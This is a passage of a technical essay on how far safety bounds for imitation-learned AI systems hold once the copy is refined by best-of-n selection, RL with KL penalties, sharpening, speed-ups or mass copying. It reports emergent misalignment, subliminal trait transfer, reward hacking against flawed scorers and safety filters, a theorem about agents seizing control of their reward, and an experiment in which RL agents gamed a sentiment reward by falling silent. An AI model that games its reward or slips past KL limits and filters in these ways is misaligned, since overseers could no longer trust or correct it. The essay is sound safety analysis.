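The size and stability of the effect are less certain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to small details of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because of a difference in answer length. When the experimenters removed that difference, the models again cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

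Domingues and colleagues tried to separate the effect from such artefacts. They trained eight models on thirteen harmful datasets and excluded test questions from the same subject area as the training data. As controls, they also trained models on the prompts from twelve of the datasets, paired with good answers, and these models showed almost no broad misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways, for example by deceiving or by using toxic language, so a single score would miss much of what the training had changed.

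### Traits that the data don't show

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is stranger because the training data look harmless. In one experiment, a language model that had been made to show a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, came to show the same preference. The effect largely depended on the two models sharing a base model.

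A short calculation shows how this is possible. Let both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's later training change its parameters by a small amount $\delta$. For any input $x$, let $J_x$ be the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. The outputs of teacher and student then differ by about $J_x\delta$. One small step of training the student towards the teacher's output changes its parameters by $\eta J_x^{\top}J_x\delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

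$$\delta^{\top}\big(\eta J_x^{\top}J_x\,\delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J_x\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher in the direction of $\delta$, whatever the input is about. If $\delta$ includes a liking for owls, training on numbers can pass some of that liking to the student. The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't determine how strong the trait becomes. It also requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, so it gives no reason to expect human demonstrators to pass their traits to a model this way.

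Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment pose different problems for the safety argument. In subliminal learning, the teacher has the trait, so the student is a more complete copy than the data would suggest. A limit $k$ on hidden loss might still apply if it covered everything the teacher would do, including things the demonstrations never show. In emergent misalignment, the people who wrote the insecure code needn't have wanted anyone electrocuted. The behaviour comes from elsewhere in the model's training, so no amount of information about those people would provide a limit.

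The owl experiment and the studies of emergent misalignment show that supervised copying can produce behaviour that is absent from the demonstrations, which a student must also do to beat a consistent supervisor. Neither effect is an example of superior skill, since the owl experiment measured a preference and the misalignment studies measured harmful answers. Domingues and colleagues tracked general ability mainly to avoid mistaking a loss of competence for misalignment. The results do not show that a student becomes more harmful as it outperforms its teacher, or that stronger students pick up more unintended traits.

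### Whose behaviour sets the limit?

Measured against the teachers who supplied the lessons, the learners in this section depart by very different amounts.

| Learner | Largest ratio for one action | Largest ratio for a run | Can it do what no teacher did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy that sees and remembers everything | 1 | 1 | No |
| Exact copy that can't see or remember everything | 1 | No limit | Yes, by joining runs |
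| Learner asked for a combination outside the data | No limit | No limit | Yes |
| Student that beats a supervisor with fixed answers | No limit | No limit | Yes, it must |

For a language model, one could instead compare the student before and after the lessons. Suppose the lessons only change how much weight the model gives to different kinds of author. If the rarest kind wrote a share $w$ of the original text, its weight can rise at most from $w$ to 1, so no complete text becomes more than $1/w$ times as likely as before. With one-sided effects, the expected hidden loss is then at most $k_0/w$, where $k_0$ is the model's hidden loss before the lessons. In the example of the malicious authors, $w$ is 1% and the limit is $100k_0$.

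This comparison is practical because both models assign a probability to any given text, so an engineer can calculate how much more likely the lessons have made it. That is rarely possible with human demonstrators. But the lessons may do more than change how much weight the model gives each author, and the engineer can't check every possible text. The limit also depends on $k_0$, which covers whatever the earlier model would do, including its imitations of swindlers and any combinations of facts that none of its authors could have made. The good conduct of the people who later gave the lessons doesn't change $k_0$.

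## Search, selection and reward training on top of a copy

The learners described so far get their advantage from their data or from how they generalise. Engineers can also optimise a finished copy for the stated objective. The most powerful method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

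The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RL on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, as central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. Cohen and colleagues describe all cutting-edge language models of their time as RL agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. The strongest models of late 2026 very probably follow a similar recipe. Their superhuman results are poor evidence that imitation learners can outperform their teachers, because checking each answer gives the model information that the demonstrations did not contain.

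Let $D$ be the copy's distribution over answers before any search, selection or reward training, and let $k$ be an upper bound on its expected hidden loss. This loss may already be higher than the human teachers', because the copy is imperfect.

### Keeping the best of n answers

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the copy writes $n$ answers independently, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Each answer is still an imitation of what people tend to write, but the choice among them depends only on the score.

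An answer can't win unless the copy writes it at least once, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the copy's probability of writing it in a single attempt. Whatever the scoring rule, best-of-n therefore makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution for the case where no two answers have the same score:

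$$D_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^{-}(y)^n.$$

Here $F(y)$ is the chance that a single attempt scores no higher than $y$, and $F^{-}(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For a rare answer at the top of the ranking, the result is close to $nD(y)$, so the limit is nearly exact.

If hidden effects can only be harmful, the expected hidden loss from best-of-n is at most $nk$, the same as for a quantiliser with $q = 1/n$. The quantiliser gets more reward for the same guarantee. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, best-of-10 averages 90.9 and a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ averages 95. But best-of-n is much easier to run, because it doesn't require knowing where the top tenth begins.

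The limit of $nk$ covers only the selected answer. If the candidates are real attempts, such as $n$ trades or $n$ test flights, the rejected ones do harm too. The average total harm is then $n$ times the average harm of one attempt, however the engineer chooses between them.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that a formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, is only an upper limit, though researchers had often treated it as exact. For $n = 10$, the formula gives 1.40 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without end as $n$ increases.

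Engineers can also divide an answer into blocks and keep the best of $n$ candidates for each block before moving to the next. According to Beirami and colleagues, this generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates. But the limit on the ratio is much weaker, because the limits for each block multiply. Choosing the best of 10 in each of five blocks can make a complete answer up to 100,000 times as likely.

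### Chasing an imperfect score

The more candidates best-of-n compares, the more likely it is that the winner scored highest because of an error in the score. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winner has often outbid everyone else because he overestimated what the item is worth.

Suppose the scorer ranks answers from 0 to 100 and an answer's true quality equals its rank, except in the top 5%, where the answers are worthless and rank highly only because of errors in the scorer.

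| Candidates | Average score | Chance of a worthless winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5% | 45 |
| 4 | 80 | 19% | 62 |
| 14 | 93 | 51% | 43 |
| 100 | 99 | 99% | 0.6 |

True quality peaks at four candidates. With 14 it is already lower than with no selection at all, although the score is still rising.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on 60,000 answers by a small language model to a single prompt. They made the score wrong only for the top answers, so that higher scores among them went with lower quality. When this affected the top 5% of answers, a softer selection rule beat ordinary best-of-$n$ by about 10% once $n$ reached 50.

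Khalaf and colleagues also tested scores with naturally occurring errors. A reward model called AlpacaRM, trained on human preferences, supplied the "true" scores. They trained much smaller models to predict its preferences, in some cases after corrupting a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. In some runs the true score rose and then fell as $n$ grew. When a small model's scores conflicted with the true score throughout, the best policy was not to select at all.

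Their theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is weaker than its name suggests. Under its assumptions, true quality has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, so it may rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which it rises throughout. A score that is always five points too high is wrong about every answer but ranks them all correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that selection picks.

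The same paper describes a 2026 case in which a change to a prompt raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, but did not improve the model's precision at finding defects.

Because there is at most one peak, Khalaf and colleagues could write an algorithm that finds the best $n$. The algorithm needs a sample of true scores for calibration, so it can't protect against a harm nobody has thought to measure.

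*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that a learned safety filter lets some unsafe answers through, and that selection by reward can then favour them. Suppose 1% of answers are unsafe, and the filter catches nine in ten of these and passes every safe one. Only about one accepted answer in 1,000 is unsafe. But if unsafe answers score highest, the best of 100 accepted answers will be unsafe 9.6% of the time.

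### Filtering and retraining

Engineers can train the model on the selected outputs instead of repeating the selection for every question. Beirami and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2 used best-of-n outputs for further training. This is still behavioural cloning, but the model imitates a selection of its own outputs instead of a person.

In an early example with human data, Carey (2019) ranked recorded runs by a flawed stated objective, trained clones called quantilisers on the best fraction $q$, and measured how well they did on the true objective. Carey compared them with ordinary clones and with programs trained to maximise the stated objective.

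| Game | Recorded runs | Stated objective | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three games. The quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat the ordinary clone in Hopper, but the quantilisers in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse than the clones. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilisation outperformed the baselines is therefore too favourable.

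In theory, Video Pinball should have had the best results, because it was the only one of the three games with a guarantee. A shortage of data may explain why it didn't. The top 1% of its 380 runs is about four runs. Carey's guarantee concerns an ideal quantiliser, and a clone trained on four runs is a poor approximation of one. In Hopper, the top 1% is about 38 runs. Leaning forward was also correlated with good performance among Hopper's human players, so the stated objective selected runs that were worth copying.

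Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) analysed this trade-off for single actions in *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*. Their method estimates the value of each recorded action, discards those whose value falls below a chosen quantile $\tau$ of the values of the teacher's actions in the same situation, and clones the rest. With $\tau = 0.9$ it keeps about a tenth of the actions, and an exact clone is at most 10 times as likely as the teacher to take any of them. But the largest error term in their bound on the improvement typically grows in proportion to $(1-\tau)^{-3/2}$, so raising $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by about 11.

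Repeating the process weakens the limit quickly. Each round of best-of-10 can make an answer up to 10 times as likely as in the round before, so five rounds can make it up to 100,000 times as likely. By the best-of-n formula, one round of exact retraining changes the chance that an answer scores no higher than $y$ from $F(y)$ to $F(y)^{10}$. After five rounds the chance is $F(y)^{100{,}000}$, the same as for the best of 100,000 answers from the original model. If the original model gave the highest-scoring answer once in 100,000 attempts, the retrained model gives it 63% of the time.

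Retraining makes extreme selection practical because each round needs only 10 candidates per example, whereas picking the best of 100,000 for every question would take a great deal of compute. Each round also adds copying errors, and the next round selects among these too, so for real models even the factor of 100,000 is not a firm limit.

### Sharpening the copy

All these methods need a score. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved a model's answers without one, by favouring whatever the model itself already considered most probable. They raised the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescaled:

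$$D_\alpha(y) = \frac{D(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{z} D(z)^{\alpha}}.$$

Lowering the temperature does this for each token separately. In the earlier chess example, a bishop move has 40% support and two knight moves have 30% each. Lowering the temperature to $1/4$ reduces the bishop move's share to 16%, because the model generates the first letter before the rest of the move, and the letter shared by the knight moves has 60% support. Sharpening the complete moves with $\alpha = 4$ instead raises the bishop move's share to 61%.

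Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximated the distribution. Their program generates part of an answer, picks a random point in it, regenerates everything after that point, and chooses between the two versions based largely on the probability the model assigns to each. This took nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, one 7-billion-parameter model solved 49.6% at ordinary temperature, 69.0% at low temperature, 74.8% with sharpening and 78.5% after RL. Low temperature alone produced most of this gain. On programming problems, which the RL had not covered, the model scored 57.3% with sharpening and 53.7% after RL.

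Two studies from October 2026 are more sceptical. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that such programs never come close to the distribution they are supposed to sample. One method develops 64 drafts side by side, but the final drafts had only six different beginnings among them. Plain best-of-n, scored by the model's own probability, achieved most of the same gains. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the sharpened distribution properly, the benefits were erratic and depended on the model and the task.

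In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried Karan and Du's method on harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The method gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Sharpening seems to work when the model's most likely answer is usually right, which majority voting also requires.

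Sharpening stays closer to imitation than the other ways of pushing a copy, because it adds no outside goal. It still has no useful limit, since the ratio for a complete answer can reach $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the most probable answer. The derivation is the same as for temperature. In an answer of 600 tokens with an average token probability of 0.9, $p$ is about $4 \times 10^{-28}$. Sharpening also removes rare precautions, as a low temperature does.

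### Reward with a KL penalty

In RL, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$E_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, D),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution, which Beirami and colleagues restate, multiplies the copy's probability of each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Talwar and colleagues show that sharpening is the special case in which the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability, multiplied by a constant.

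The copy still determines where training starts and the penalty for moving away from it, but the reward now determines what counts as success. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and training finds the exact solution, no answer becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the copy. That limit is about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$ and about 500 million for $\beta = 0.05$. There is no such limit if the reward has no maximum.

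Engineers often judge the result by its total KL divergence, and a limit on this gives no cap at all. Suppose the copy takes some action once in a billion decisions, and the trained policy takes it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves like the copy. The divergence is

$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-9}} \approx 0.161 - 0.010 = 0.151.$$

Suppose the copy takes a harmful action with probability one in a billion, and the trained policy takes it 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is ten million, but KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the trained policy's actions. The natural logarithm of ten million is only about 16, so an action taken 1% of the time adds about 0.16 to the divergence. If the action does a billion units of harm, the copy's expected hidden loss is 1 and the trained policy's is ten million.

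Best-of-10 sampling can have a KL divergence of 1.40, more than nine times that of the other policy, even though it makes no output more than 10 times as likely. Someone who chose the policy with the lower KL divergence would therefore choose the more dangerous one.

A KL limit rules out any action the copy gives zero probability. It is also safer than a limit on total variation distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. When the reward is flawed, these may be the actions the agent should avoid.

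### Why an uncertain imitator gives way

The main theorem in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* covers a base policy that imitates humans very well but not perfectly. The imitator, $\xi$, is an ideal Bayesian reasoner that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler explanations count for more. An RL agent then maximises a utility $U$, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from $\xi$ over the rest of its lifetime.

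Suppose an event $E$ happens for the first time. Let $v$ be any value below the highest expected utility that the agent could achieve from then on, as judged by $\xi$. Theorem 1 states that some policy achieves more than $v$ at a limited cost in divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < \Delta \ln 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d.$$

$K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, $h$ is the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. (The printed theorem divides by $\ln 2$, but the proof supports multiplying.)

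The proof pairs each program on the imitator's list with a variant that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then pursues $U$. Since $E$ has never happened, both programs fit the records equally well. The variant is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so it has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. Together, the variants therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, so the imitator gives pursuing $U$ at least that much probability once $E$ happens. An agent that pursues $U$ from that point diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta \ln 2$.

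If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the total is about 69 nats, however long the agent acts. Over a million tokens, that is 0.00007 nats per token, which would look negligible to anyone monitoring the average.

The result doesn't depend on what the demonstrators were like, and it applies even if no person would ever do what the agent does. More data hardly helps, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even reaching a particular step counts as an unprecedented event, and a round-numbered step such as $10^{12}$ has a very short description.

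A tight enough limit on the total would still exclude the policy in the theorem. With a lifetime limit of 10 nats, the agent could not make a switch that requires 69. But an agent that improves in ordinary ways, departing from its base by just 0.01 nats per decision, uses 10,000 nats in a million decisions. A limit loose enough to allow that would also allow the switch.

The theorem shows that a dangerous policy can fit within the budget, but not that training will find it. The theorem's imitator is also an idealisation that no computer could run. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent is clever enough to see that it could get the most reward by taking control of the reward itself. They recommend using the active imitator described earlier as the base policy. As long as the true demonstrator is among that imitator's leading candidates, any KL limit relative to the imitator is at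 least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrator.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An RL agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. Another program rated each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

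The unmodified model also served as the base policy. The team first tried a constant penalty per token, as developers usually do, but had trouble tuning it. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and a stronger penalty kept it from learning anything. The team therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10. The team discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

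The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which the rating program scores as neutral, at 0.5. Agents with 20 nats used much of their allowance early to become silent. Staying silent then used very little, because a model that has seen several empty messages predicts more of them. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agents did not have enough to change the spacing and were silent only part of the time.

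With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make a one-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitated them.

In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 chose the unmodified model over the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. Another experiment doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, which halves the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agents sent empty messages about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents sent them more often. A small average divergence per token therefore gives little assurance about how an agent will behave over a long run.

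The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can find a simple behaviour that its base model fails to rule out, and can then stick to it with little penalty. In the theorem, however, the behaviour is simple because it is the best strategy, whereas silence was well rewarded but simple for a different reason. A rude teacher is also very different from an agent that seizes control of its reward.

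One objection to the general argument is that it treats behaviour and reward unequally. In a situation unlike any in the records, the agent has to extrapolate what will earn a reward. If it can do that, it can presumably also extrapolate what normal behaviour would be, so a penalty for abnormal behaviour would still work.

One reply is that goals carry over to new situations more easily than methods do. People can recognise a won chess game, a safe arrival or a cure for malaria even when they would never have thought of the steps that led there. This makes the objection less convincing for the tasks where a system would be most useful. The agent also needs to find only one strategy that earns a high reward, while the imitator has to rule out every strategy that people would not use. But the objection does show that the problem depends on how uncertain the imitator is. An imitator that generalised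 human norms very confidently and correctly would leave the agent much less to exploit.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers usually test whether reward training teaches a model anything, or only makes it use what it learned by imitation more reliably, with pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts.

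*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises an influential 2025 study, which found that a model trained with RL often beats the original model on the first attempt but loses that advantage, or even falls behind, when both get many attempts. On this evidence, RL mostly moves probability towards solutions that the copy could already find. This is plausibly because a model gets no reward for a problem it never solves during training, so it learns nothing from the hardest problems. The 2026 paper argues that training on problems in a suitable order can overcome this and extend what the model can solve.

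*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL does create new abilities, because improving the small steps a model can already manage makes long solutions possible. Suppose a proof has 10 steps and the copy gets each one right 30% of the time. It then completes the proof about six times in a million attempts. If training triples the success rate for each step to 90%, the model completes the proof 35% of the time, about 59,000 times as often as before.

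This suggests the dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every text some probability, so no solution is entirely new to it. A pass@256 test will probably count a solution as present if the model finds it in more than about 0.3% of attempts. By that standard the proof is a new ability, even though the model could already do each step.

Zhang and colleagues, who found no benefit from sharpening on the AIME, also measured where the gains from RL arise. Their RL-trained model solved 19.3% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 10.0% for the original model. They then generated answers with the original model, but used the RL-trained model's choice whenever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. Replacing these tokens, only 4% of the total, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained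 model always did, was enough to recover 35%.

With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL-trained model solved 61.4%. The original model evidently had most of the knowledge it needed but went wrong at a few decisive points. RL also seems to have removed some useful variety. However, the models were small, and strong school students can solve these problems, so the results are weak evidence about what much longer training adds to the largest models.

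The 4% figure is misleading about hidden loss. A typical combined response had about 6,200 tokens, of which about 250 came from the RL-trained model. The original model did not rank any of these 250 first, so it gave each a probability of at most one half. Always choosing them at least doubled each one's probability. The exact response is therefore at least $2^{250}$, or about $10^{75}$, times as likely as under the original model. This is not dangerous in a mathematics test, but knowing that training changed only a few tokens is not enough to judge what the whole run does.

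### Limits for a copy under pressure

The limits below compare each system with the copy it started from.

| Method | Largest ratio for one action | Largest ratio for a whole answer or run |
|---|---|---|
| Best of $n$ complete answers | No fixed limit | $n$ |
| Best of $n$ at each of $T$ steps | $n$ | $n^T$ |
| $r$ rounds of best-of-n, exact retraining | No fixed limit | $n^r$ |
| Exact copy of the top fraction $q$ of actions in each situation | $1/q$ | $(1/q)^T$ |
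| Sharpening of complete answers | No fixed limit | $1/p$ |
| RL with penalty $\beta$ and reward from 0 to 1, exact solution | No fixed limit | $e^{1/\beta}$ |
| RL with a KL budget | No limit | No limit |

Selecting complete answers can change the probability of a single choice by far more than a factor of $n$. Suppose an answer begins with a mistake that nearly always ruins it. The few selected answers that begin this way almost all recover, so the recovering step after the mistake can be thousands of times as likely as in the copy. The limit for the complete answer still holds because answers that begin this way are seldom selected.

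The limits for RL assume that training finds the exact solution. Real training adjusts parameters that affect every situation, including those where nobody gave a reward, and the earlier experiments with insecure code showed how widely training on a narrow task can change behavior. If hidden effects can also be beneficial, with no limit on the benefit, none of these methods has a guarantee.

The exact methods never take an action to which the copy gives zero probability, but a language model gives every action at least some probability. Suppose the teachers never take some harmful action, but their copy takes it by mistake once in a million attempts. If that action also has the highest score, best-of-1,000 takes it about once in 1,000 attempts, and five rounds of best-of-10 with retraining raise the rate to almost one in ten.

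## Running faster, in many copies, or past the end of the lesson

A learner can outperform its teachers without making better choices if it works faster, in more copies or for longer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observed that superhuman imitators typically carry out human action sequences faster and smooth out people's inconsistencies. Carey likewise expected exact imitation to offer little except speed. If every step matches what the teachers would do, any extra danger must come from the run as a whole or from the number of runs.

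### Robots that outpace their teachers

People who demonstrate a task by remote control usually move the robot slowly. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) reports that operators in a standard set of simulated tasks used only a third to two thirds of the movement the robot's controller allows.

In *SAIL*, Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system that runs a cloned policy faster than its demonstrations. It slows down for delicate steps such as grasping, follows the planned path with a stiffer controller, and continues with its current plan while the network computes the next one. They compared it with a baseline that simply runs a cloned policy at a higher fixed rate. Speed-ups are relative to the demonstrations, and each system attempted each real-world task ten times.

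| Task | SAIL: speed-up | SAIL: success | Simple version: speed-up | Simple version: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift (simulated) | 4.0 | 100% | 1.6 | 95% |
| Can (simulated) | 3.2 | 92% | 2.5 | 87% |
| Square (simulated) | 1.2 | 86% | 2.2 | 55% |
| Stack (simulated) | 3.5 | 98% | 2.3 | 98% |
| Mug cleanup (simulated) | 2.1 | 72% | 1.7 | 56% |
| Stacking cups | 1.8 | 40% | 1.9 | 10% |
| Wiping a board | 3.3 | 70% | 2.3 | 90% |
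| Baking | 2.5 | 100% | 2.3 | 90% |
| Folding cloth | 2.2 | 30% | 2.1 | 10% |
| Plating fruit | 2.7 | 80% | 1.7 | 60% |
| Packing chicken | 2.3 | 90% | 1.3 | 40% |
| Serving with two arms | 2.4 | 70% | 1.4 | 40% |

In simulation, SAIL's success rate was never more than five percentage points below that of a clone running at normal speed. The real-robot figures compare only two fast systems, so they don't show how much the extra speed lowered the success rate.

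Engineers can also speed up the demonstrations before training. In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) mainly sped up the parts where precision seemed to matter less. The robots trained on these demonstrations worked up to three times as fast and completed at least as many tasks. They sometimes succeeded more often because a shorter run contains fewer decisions.

### Why faster motion is a different task

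Doubling the speed of a movement doubles every velocity and quadruples every acceleration. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) adds that changing the speed changes how well the robot follows its commands and what happens when it touches something. In one simulated task, SAIL's robot sometimes threw a can out of the workspace because the can had too much momentum. Smaller deviations also bring the robot into situations that its teachers' demonstrations don't cover, where errors can compound.

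Li and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the controller in their simulations, which moves the robot's hand at most 5 centimetres along each axis in a twentieth of a second. To double the speed, an engineer merges each pair of successive commands into one. The robot can carry out the result if two movements of 2 centimetres become one of 4. But when two movements of 4 centimetres become one of 8, the hand still moves only 5, so the policy learns to expect a position that the robot never reaches.

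At 1.5 times the demonstrated speed, 30% of the merged commands in the can task exceeded the controller's limit, and the retrained policy succeeded in 87% of attempts, compared with 92% at normal speed. At twice the speed, 60% of commands exceeded the limit and the success rate fell to 60%. At three times the speed, 72% exceeded it and the success rate fell to 1%. When Li and colleagues merged commands only as far as the controller allowed, the success rate was 96%, but the average successful attempt shortened only from 110 steps to 92.

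A sped-up robot's hidden loss per run therefore has no limit, even if the robot copies its teachers' commands perfectly. The teachers never threw the can, so their safety record is no evidence of what the can might hit.

An exact copy is as likely to write a given essay on a fast computer as on a slow one. The limit $k$ therefore still holds if nothing else happens until the copy finishes, but often other things do happen in the meantime. A clerk who misreads a rule might make 20 wrong payments before a customer phones to complain. A copy working 1,000 times as fast would make 20,000 in the same time.

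### Many copies on one problem

Groups of people can outperform their members. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* mentions pooled predictions, markets, and trivia teams that adopt whichever answer the group finds most credible. Identical copies of a learner gain less from comparing answers, because they differ only by chance or by what they have just been working on, but they can still divide up the work.

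Pace's *Humans Consulting HCH* describes the best-known proposal of this kind, Paul Christiano's HCH. A person called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh in effect consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

A finite version shows how much work this makes possible. If each copy works for one hour and can pass on ten smaller questions, a tree with three levels below the first copy contains

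$$1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}111$$

hours of work. Two more levels bring the total to 111,111 hours, which is longer than anyone's career.

No copy thinks for more than an hour, so the tree works more like a bureaucracy than like one person thinking for a long time. It can solve a hard problem only if the problem can be divided into hour-long pieces, and nobody knows how many important problems can be. Copies also misunderstand some of their questions. At a rate of 1%, a tree of 1,111 copies contains about 11 misunderstandings, any of which could spoil the final answer. Copies of one person might understand each other unusually well, but they would also tend to overlook the same ambiguities.

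The expected hidden loss of the whole tree is at most $1{,}111k$ if harm arises separately within each answer, where $k$ is the limit for one answer to such questions. But records of people working alone for an hour provide no limit on harm that comes from combining the answers. One copy could find a weakness in a bank's software, another could write a program to test it and a third could schedule the program, even if none of them had information about the overall purpose.

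Running many copies also weakens Cohen and Hutter's historical argument, which is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. Organisations have conquered whole countries, but their leaders had to recruit, pay and persuade followers, any of whom could refuse. A million cooperating copies might need much less persuading, although copies of decent people might all refuse to take part.

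### Ten accidents a year

Copies that never work together still add to the total risk. Take a job in which people cause one serious accident per million working years. If a million exact copies do this job at ten times human speed, they complete ten million working years every calendar year, and the expected number of accidents is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{6} \times 10 = 10 \text{ per year}.$$

Each copy is exactly as careful as the people it imitates, and the limit $k$ on its hidden loss per run still holds. But the expected loss over $n$ runs can be as high as $nk$, and the safety argument does not limit $n$.

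People who did the same amount of work would also have ten accidents, so the copies are no worse per task. But the copies can do far more work than anyone has tested. Suppose 10,000 people have done the job for ten years without an accident. By a standard rule of thumb, we can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 accidents per 100,000 years of work. At that rate, the copies would have 300 accidents a year, even though the people had none.

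The number of runs matters most when even one accident is unacceptable. With ten independent accidents expected in the year, the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-10}$, or 99.995%. The number of runs also matters for the imitator that Cohen and Hutter designed with Nanda, which asks its demonstrator when unsure. Their theorem limits the probability of a rare event in one run, but the limit on the probability of at least one such event in $n$ runs can be up to $n$ times as high.

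Speed can raise the accident rate as well as the amount of work done. In SAIL's simulated can task, an ordinary clone took 5.5 seconds per success and failed 3% of the time, while the fast system took 1.8 seconds and failed 8% of the time. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, successes per hour, the stated objective, rise almost threefold, from about 630 to 1,830, while failures rise eightfold, from about 20 to 160.

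### When every copy fails together

In the example, each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident in a given calendar year, which averages ten accidents a year across all the copies. If the accidents are independent, as they roughly would be among separate people, most years have between 4 and 16. The same average could also mean no accidents for millennia and then a million at once.

But suppose all the risk comes from one flaw that every copy shares, and its trigger, such as an unusual date, reaches all of them at once. Then there are no accidents in 99,999 years out of 100,000, and a million in the remaining year. The average is still ten accidents a year, but the standard deviation is about 3,162 instead of 3.2, which is 1,000 times as large.

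The harm can also be more than a million times that of one accident. If one hospital's pharmacy stops working, other hospitals can fill its prescriptions, but they can't if every pharmacy stops on the same day. A limit of $k$ on each run doesn't cover the added harm when many runs fail together.

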